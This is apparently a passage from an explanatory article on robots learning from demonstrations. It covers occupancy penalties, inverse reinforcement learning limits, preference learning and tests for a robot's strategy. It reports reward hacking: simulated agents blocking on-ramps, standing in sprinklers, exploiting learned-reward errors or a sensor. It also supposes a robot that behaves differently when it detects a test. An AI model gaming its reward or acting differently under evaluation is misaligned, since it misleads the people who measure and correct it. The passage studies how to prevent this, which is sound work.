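where both improvements are in standard deviations and χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures. With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a measured improvement of 0.8 guarantees a true improvement of at least 0.25. They also prove that penalties on action probabilities, including KL divergence, can't give such a guarantee in general. Whatever the strength, in some environments the penalised score rises while the true reward falls.

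Chi-squared divergence also increases faster than KL divergence when a policy favours an action that the cloned policy rarely takes. If the cloned policy pushes 2% of the time, a policy that always pushes has a χ² divergence of 1/0.02 − 1, or 49. If the cloned policy pushes 0.1% of the time, the divergence is 999. The penalty uses the square root of χ², which rises from 7 to about 32 between these two cases, while KL divergence rises from 3.9 to 6.9.

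They tested the idea in four simulated environments with a deliberately flawed reward. In the traffic task, the reward was average speed, and cars trained without the penalty learned to block the on-ramps so that motorway traffic could flow. A robot watering tomatoes earned reward for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato looked watered to it. The table gives the median true reward over five runs at the best penalty strength tried; higher is better.

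| Environment | Original policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Even the ordinary KL penalty prevented most of the damage. On the pandemic and glucose tasks, however, it kept the agent only about as good as the original policy, while the occupancy penalty allowed it to improve. Choosing the best penalty strength required measuring the true reward, which an engineer with only a flawed reward could not do. However, the occupancy penalty tended to work over a wider range of strengths.

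For the can task, an occupancy penalty could correct the misleading comparison between a shifted grasp and a push. If it compares only the can's position, a grasp with slightly different joint commands should receive almost no penalty, because the can still rises and travels through the air. A push would receive a large penalty, because the can slides across parts of the table where the cloned policy rarely puts it.

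Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the occupancy difference with a discriminator network, much like the one Zhu and colleagues used for their imitation reward, so the choice of inputs matters in the same way. But the comparison is still with the cloned policy, so if that policy already often pushes cans by accident, sliding cans will add little to the penalty.

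## What demonstrations can and cannot specify

Keeping a robot's behavior close to its demonstrations is worthwhile only if somebody wants it to keep the demonstrated strategy. The recordings alone can't show whether somebody does, because engineers collect them for two reasons. One is to help the robot find the reward. A cloned policy that gets the can beside the pot in one attempt out of ten provides some successes to learn from during trial and error. The other is to specify how to do the task, as when a nurse shows a robot how to hand a patient a cup.

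A demonstration can lead a learner to the reward without showing how anyone wants the task done. It only has to succeed, so the demonstrator can use whichever strategy is easiest to perform or program, which may have nothing to do with what anyone prefers. Even if the demonstrator means to show the right way of working, the recording contains the grip, path, speed and choice of hand, with nothing to mark which of these matter.

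### A hundred grasps and three possible goals

Suppose that 100 demonstrations show a robot grasping a can, lifting it and putting it down beside a pot. Each of these rewards fits them:

- 1 if the can ends up beside the pot
- 1 if the can ends up beside the pot and the robot never dragged it
- 1 if the robot lifted the can, wherever it ended up

Every demonstration earns the maximum under all three rewards, which differ only on attempts that nobody recorded. Pushing the can earns 1 only under the first reward, and lifting it but putting it down at the wrong end of the table earns 1 only under the third.

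If a demonstrator never pushes in 100 attempts, that can be good evidence that they mind pushing, but it depends on which alternatives they considered. In a common model, people choose each option with a probability proportional to exp(β × its reward), where a higher β means fewer mistakes. The table gives the probability of 100 grasps in a row under each reward, with β = 5.

| Options the demonstrator considered | Can beside pot | Beside pot, never dragged | Can lifted |
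|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Grasp or push | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Grasp, push, or lift and put down elsewhere | 6 × 10⁻³¹ | 0.26 | 6 × 10⁻³¹ |

If the demonstrator was choosing between a grasp and a push, 100 grasps all but rule out the first reward. If putting the can down elsewhere was also an option, the same grasps all but rule out the third as well. But if the demonstrator considered only grasping, perhaps because an engineer had written a script that always grasps, the recordings favour none of the three rewards, and 900 more wouldn't change that.

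In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) studied what happens when a learner is wrong about which options the demonstrator considered. In one experiment, a simulated demonstrator had to cross a grid that contained lava, and considered only routes that ended at the goal square. The best route under the true reward avoided the lava and never reached the goal, so the demonstrator gave a long route through some lava instead. The learner assumed that the demonstrator had considered the lava-free route and rejected it, so it inferred a badly wrong reward. In tests with randomly chosen sets of options, the typical error did no harm, but a few did a great deal. In the worst cases, the learner inferred the opposite of the truth.

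### What a learner can infer about the reward

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer a reward from behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the full set of rewards under which a given policy is optimal. A reward belongs to this set if, in every state, the policy's action leads to at least as much return as any other action. A reward of zero everywhere always belongs, since it makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell assume that the demonstrator acts optimally and that the reward depends only on the state.

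To choose from this large set, they suggested taking the reward that most clearly separates the demonstrated policy from the alternatives. In the can example, if the state records whether the robot has dragged the can, this rule selects "never dragged" over "beside the pot" even if nobody minds pushing, because a push and a grasp score equally under "beside the pot".

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly how much remains unknown after unlimited data. They first consider a demonstrator who is optimal and uses every optimal action some of the time. A reward R fits this demonstrator's policy if there is some function Ψ of the state for which

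the average of R(s,a,s′) + γΨ(s′) ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality for the optimal actions and only for them. Here Ψ(s) is the return that an optimal policy would get from s. The condition puts no limit on how far the left side can fall below the right for the other actions. Optimal behaviour therefore reveals which actions are best but not how much worse the others are. If a successful grasp is worth 1, a successful push could be worth 0.99 or −1,000.

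Recordings reveal less about the reward than the full policy does, because they don't show what the demonstrator would do in states it never reached. Skalse and colleagues prove that the reward in those states can be almost anything, as long as it doesn't make entering them attractive. For example, the reward could include 10 for sliding the can to the pot if it also included −10 for the first contact that starts the slide. A robot that found the can already sliding would then have an incentive to keep it moving.

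A demonstrator who makes mistakes reveals more, if the learner knows how mistakes depend on reward. Under the model in the table, someone who grasps 99 times and pushes once values the grasp about 0.92 more than the push (ln 99 / 5). Some ambiguity remains, because, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* explains, if two rewards produce the same behaviour, the data have the same distribution under both, so no method can tell them apart.

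The main theorem in this 2026 lecture note covers rewards that differ by a potential, like the shaping rewards that leave the optimal policy unchanged. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for continuous states and actions, such as joint angles and motor commands, and adds that the reward can vary freely wherever the expert never goes.

These ambiguities are often harmless. Skalse and colleagues point out that most kinds of data are good enough for computing an optimal policy in the same environment, since all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same best actions. But a real robot may be far from optimal. If it succeeds in only 30% of its attempts to grasp the can and 60% of its attempts to push it, the right choice depends on how much worse a push is than a grasp, which optimal demonstrations don't show.

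The ambiguity also matters when the environment changes. Suppose a push in the simulator slides the can 90% of the time and tips it over 10% of the time. A reward of 1 for sliding and 0 for tipping averages 0.9 per push, but so does a reward of 0 for sliding and 9 for tipping. Data that depend only on these averages can't distinguish the two rewards. If the can tips half the time on a real table, the first reward averages 0.5 and the second 4.5, so a robot trained on the second would learn to knock cans over. Skalse and colleagues prove that where the new environment behaves differently, a reward learned from such data could take any value. Their result assumes that the reward can depend on an action's outcome as well as on the action itself.

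### When the demonstrator's reasoning is unknown

All of these results assume that the learner knows how the demonstrator turns preferences into actions. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) note that the usual models of this process are too simple for people, who tend to discount the future inconsistently and to care about risk. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what a learner could infer if it had no such model but knew exactly what the demonstrator would do in every state.

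A person can be modelled as a reward and a planner, which is the rule that turns the reward into behaviour. Any reward can then fit any behaviour, because the planner might ignore the reward. Someone who always grasps cans may like grasping and plan well, hate grasping and plan as badly as possible, or have no preference and grasp from habit. Whatever policy the learner adopts, at least one reward that fits the behaviour makes that policy's loss at least half the largest possible loss.

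Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behavior doesn't reveal what the person wants. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward. In any reasonable programming language, explanations such as pure habit are close to the shortest possible. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the length, so simplicity can't distinguish what a person wants from its opposite. They also argue, without proving it, that a sensible account of human preferences and biases would be much longer.

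Learning from people is still possible, since people judge one another's intentions all the time. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want, and that a learner needs some of these assumptions too. In the can example, an engineer could supply one by stating that the demonstrator was free to push and chose not to.

A learner can sometimes avoid the problem by copying the right features of the behaviour. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. If the robot matches the demonstrator's average on every feature, it earns the same average return as the demonstrator, whatever the weights are. If one of the features is the distance the can slides, a robot that matches the demonstrations will hardly ever push. But the engineer has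 to think of including that feature, and matching every feature also rules out harmless changes.

### The case for departing from the demonstrations

Demonstrators often do a task in a particular way because their equipment limits them. Zhu and colleagues, who trained the block-clearing arm, also had people demonstrate pouring with a hand-held motion controller. People struggled even after long practice, and the trained agents did better. Gulcehre and colleagues had to let their agents choose actions more often than is usual in such work, because people found the tasks too hard to demonstrate by keyboard and mouse when actions were less frequent. It would be strange to require a robot to copy movements that its demonstrators would have avoided with better controls.

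Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Sparse Rewarded Tasks from Sub-Optimal Demonstrations*, start from the view that an agent trained only to imitate can't do better than its teacher. Their method rewards the agent for behaving like the demonstrations in a store. Whenever one of the agent's own attempts scores higher than the worst run in the store, the method adds that attempt, and the agent learns to imitate it too.

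This is a sensible way to improve on poor demonstrations, but it can gradually change what counts as a demonstration. If all the original grasps earned 1 under a success-only reward, no push could score higher, and the store would not change. If one of the grasps failed, successful pushes could enter the store, and the imitation reward would then favour pushing as well.

The designer may also care only about the result, in which case the success test is the specification. A designer who only needs boxes moved onto a warehouse shelf, for example, has no reason to prefer the demonstrator's way of moving them.

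### The case for keeping to them

People also follow many rules they would never think to write down. They don't squeeze a paper cup, scrape a pan across a polished table or swing a knife past somebody's face. Their demonstrations follow these rules, but a reward for success omits them. A robot that pushes a full can may spill it, scratch the table or wear out its gripper, and still score 1. Human strategies may also tolerate variation that training never tested, as Rajeswaran and colleagues suggested for their hand policies.

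The disagreement therefore depends on how completely the success test measures what matters. Letting the robot look for a better strategy makes sense in a simulator, where a scratched table does no harm. In a kitchen, the designer may discover a missing rule only after the robot has broken it. A robot that follows the demonstrations more closely than necessary loses some speed or reliability, which lowers its score, but the damage done by one that departs from them may go unmeasured. This is a good reason to keep the demonstrated strategy by default in places where people live and work, until somebody has examined the alternative.

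### Writing the limits into the reward

If the designer knows that dragging is unacceptable, the most direct remedy is to penalize it in the reward. Suppose that success earns a reward of 1, dragging the can carries a penalty of c, and 30% of grasps and 60% of pushes succeed. Every push drags the can, so its expected reward is 0.6 − c. If clumsy grasps also drag the can in 40% of attempts, the expected reward of a grasp is 0.3 − 0.4c. Grasping is then better than pushing when c exceeds 0.5. When c exceeds 0.75, the expected reward of a grasp is also negative, and the robot does best to leave the can alone.

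A safer option is to change the test for success so that an attempt scores 1 only if the can reaches the pot without sliding. A push then earns 0, the lowest possible score. The robot has fewer successes to learn from, though. Measuring the sliding is also easy in a simulator but requires a camera or a person in a real kitchen.

A written rule covers only what its author thought of. A robot that is forbidden to drag the can might tip it over and roll it, or throw it. Each new rule could also contain a mistake. *SmoothVLA* (2026) takes a more general approach by training robot models to move smoothly, which should prevent some jerky or damaging movements without a separate rule for each. This training would not prevent pushing, since a push can be as smooth as a grasp.

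Rewarding stages is another option. Zhu and colleagues found stage rewards easier to design than a reward for continuous progress, and less likely to produce poor behaviour. But a bonus for a stage doesn't make that stage compulsory. Suppose the robot earns 0.25 for lifting the can and 1 for getting it to the pot, and that half of its grasps lift the can. A grasp then earns 0.125 + 0.3 = 0.425 on average, still less than the 0.6 for a push. The bonus would have to exceed 0.6 for grasping to earn more.

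The designer could instead make lifting a condition of the final reward. The robot might then lift the can a centimetre, put it down and push it the rest of the way. The condition has to cover the whole journey to rule this out, which makes it the same as the rule against sliding.

### Learning the reward from more varied demonstrations

Inferring the reward from demonstrations avoids having to list every rule, but the earlier results show that more recordings of the same behaviour add little. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) combine several imperfect demonstrators, each with a stated limit on how far from optimal they are, which excludes some rewards. Adding a demonstrator can shrink the set of rewards that fit everyone but never enlarge it, and the researchers identify exactly when the set shrinks. A second teacher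 who grasps just like the first, with the same stated limit, would exclude nothing new.

Demonstrations in different settings should be more useful, which is why Skalse and colleagues suggest combining data from several environments. An engineer could put the can in a corner where it is hard to grasp but easy to push, and tell the demonstrators that they may use any method. If they still grasp it, they probably have a reason. If they push it, the engineer has learned that pushing is acceptable and has a demonstration of it.

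### Asking people to compare attempts

People can also judge the robot's own attempts, including ones that no demonstrator would have produced. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, combined such judgements with demonstrations in nine video games. They first cloned a policy, then repeatedly showed an annotator two clips of play, each about 1.7 seconds long, and asked which was better. A network learned a reward from the answers, using the model

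probability of preferring clip 1 = exp(R₁) / [exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)],

where R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that the network assigns to the clips. The agent trained on this learned reward while the annotator continued to compare new clips.

Ibarz and colleagues' method beat imitation alone in seven of the nine games, and demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent made no progress when it learned from comparisons without demonstrations. In most of the experiments a program, not a person, made the comparisons using the game's true score, so the results are better evidence about the learning method than about human judgement. The agent also sometimes exploited errors in the learned reward.

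When the researchers did use human annotators, they told them to judge only the outcome visible in the clip. An annotator who followed this instruction in the can task would rate a successful push and a successful grasp as equal, so annotators have to know that the strategy counts if they are to teach the robot which one to use. In some runs the researchers also added automatic comparisons in which a demonstration always beat a clip of the agent's early play. In the can task, these comparisons would favour grasping, but they would equally favour every accidental habit of the demonstrators.

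What an annotator's answers reveal also depends on the type of question. Suppose the annotator ranks outcomes, always preferring a successful grasp to a successful push, and either to a failure. If the grasp is worth 1 and the failure 0, the push could be worth anything in between. A robot that succeeds with 30% of grasps and 60% of pushes should push if a successful push is worth more than 0.5, but the ranking doesn't reveal whether it is.

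Skalse and colleagues show that inconsistent answers can be more informative than consistent ones. Under the formula above, if the annotator prefers the grasp to the push 73% of the time, the grasp is worth about 1 more than the push. If the annotator prefers the push to a failure 88% of the time, the push is worth about 2 more than the failure. A push is then worth two thirds of a grasp, so a robot that pushes with 60% success is better than one that grasps with 30%. But this works only if the inconsistency reflects how close the options are, and not boredom or a blurred video. It may be more reliable to ask the annotator directly which of the two robots is better.

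Comparisons are harder to collect for real robots than for games. *SmoothVLA* says that good human preferences over robot movements are expensive and slow to gather. *Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (2025) adds that a fair comparison needs two attempts under the same conditions, which it considers infeasible in the real world. Its method instead learns from the moments when a person takes over from the robot. This could work well for the can if the person intervened whenever the robot began to push, but someone who steps in only to prevent failures would let a successful push continue.

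A newer approach specifies in the instruction how the robot should do the task. *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* (2026) trains a model both to carry out a stated preference and to recognise which preference a demonstration shows. The model then labels new demonstrations, with 96.4% accuracy in the real-robot experiment, and learns from them. The rate at which the robot followed the stated preference rose from 52.5% to 92.5% in the real-robot experiment and from 59.4% to 83.8% in simulation. When the researchers shuffled the labels, the robot followed preferences poorly, so the benefit came from matching each label to the right behaviour.

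The average success rate hardly changed, which confirms that it can't show how a robot does a task. The labels also remove some of the ambiguity in the demonstrations by naming the feature that matters. They would not preserve that feature during later training on a success-only reward, because that reward doesn't depend on whether the robot does the task in the way the instruction describes.

### Checking which strategy a robot uses

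Designers have to check that their chosen remedy worked, and the easiest way is to count how often the robot reaches each milestone in the task, as Gulcehre and colleagues did for baseball. Zhu and colleagues did something similar when they moved their block-stacking policy to a real arm. The arm stacked the blocks in only 35% of 20 trials, but it reached the block in all of them and lifted it in 80%.

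Counts like these usually show where attempts fail. They can also reveal a change of strategy if they include a step that only the demonstrated strategy needs, such as lifting the can off the table. If the robot succeeds in 61 of 100 attempts but lifts the can in only 8 of those successes, it is mostly pushing the can. The milestones need separate counts for successful attempts because a failed grasp may also leave the can on the table. The same check would have caught the sensor exploit, since the agent succeeded repeatedly without ever stacking the blocks.

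Choosing milestones requires some idea of what might change. A broader check compares the states that the robot and the demonstrators visit. An engineer could plot their paths and how far the objects moved, as Gulcehre and colleagues did to compare agents trained with and without demonstrations. Another option is to train a discriminator to tell the recordings apart. If it succeeds, someone still has to find out why, because it may be detecting only that the robot is faster. The comparison should use the demonstrations themselves rather than the cloned policy.

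People can also watch a random sample of attempts and label the strategy in each, preferably without knowing which policy produced it. If 100 successful attempts contain no pushes, the true share is probably below 3%. An automatic labeller could cover far more attempts, but one that is right 96.4% of the time would label 3.6% of attempts as pushes even if the robot never pushed. If the robot pushed in 2% of attempts, the labeller would mark about 5.5% as pushes, and most of those would be false alarms. It would therefore work best for choosing which attempts a person should watch.

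The most informative test is one in which pushing and carrying the can have different effects. An engineer could cover part of the table with a rubber mat, so that a pushed can sticks or tips over while a carried one is unaffected. The mat should look like the table, because a robot that detected it might switch to grasping for that test alone. A large fall in the success rate would suggest that the robot had been relying on pushes. As a control, the engineer could put the mat where the can never goes, to check that the robot isn't just reacting to a change in the scene.

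Tests of this kind can also measure the harm directly. The engineer can fill an open can with water and weigh it before and after each attempt. If the pushing robot spills no more than the demonstrators did, that removes one objection to its strategy. If it spills half the water, the success test needs to account for spills.
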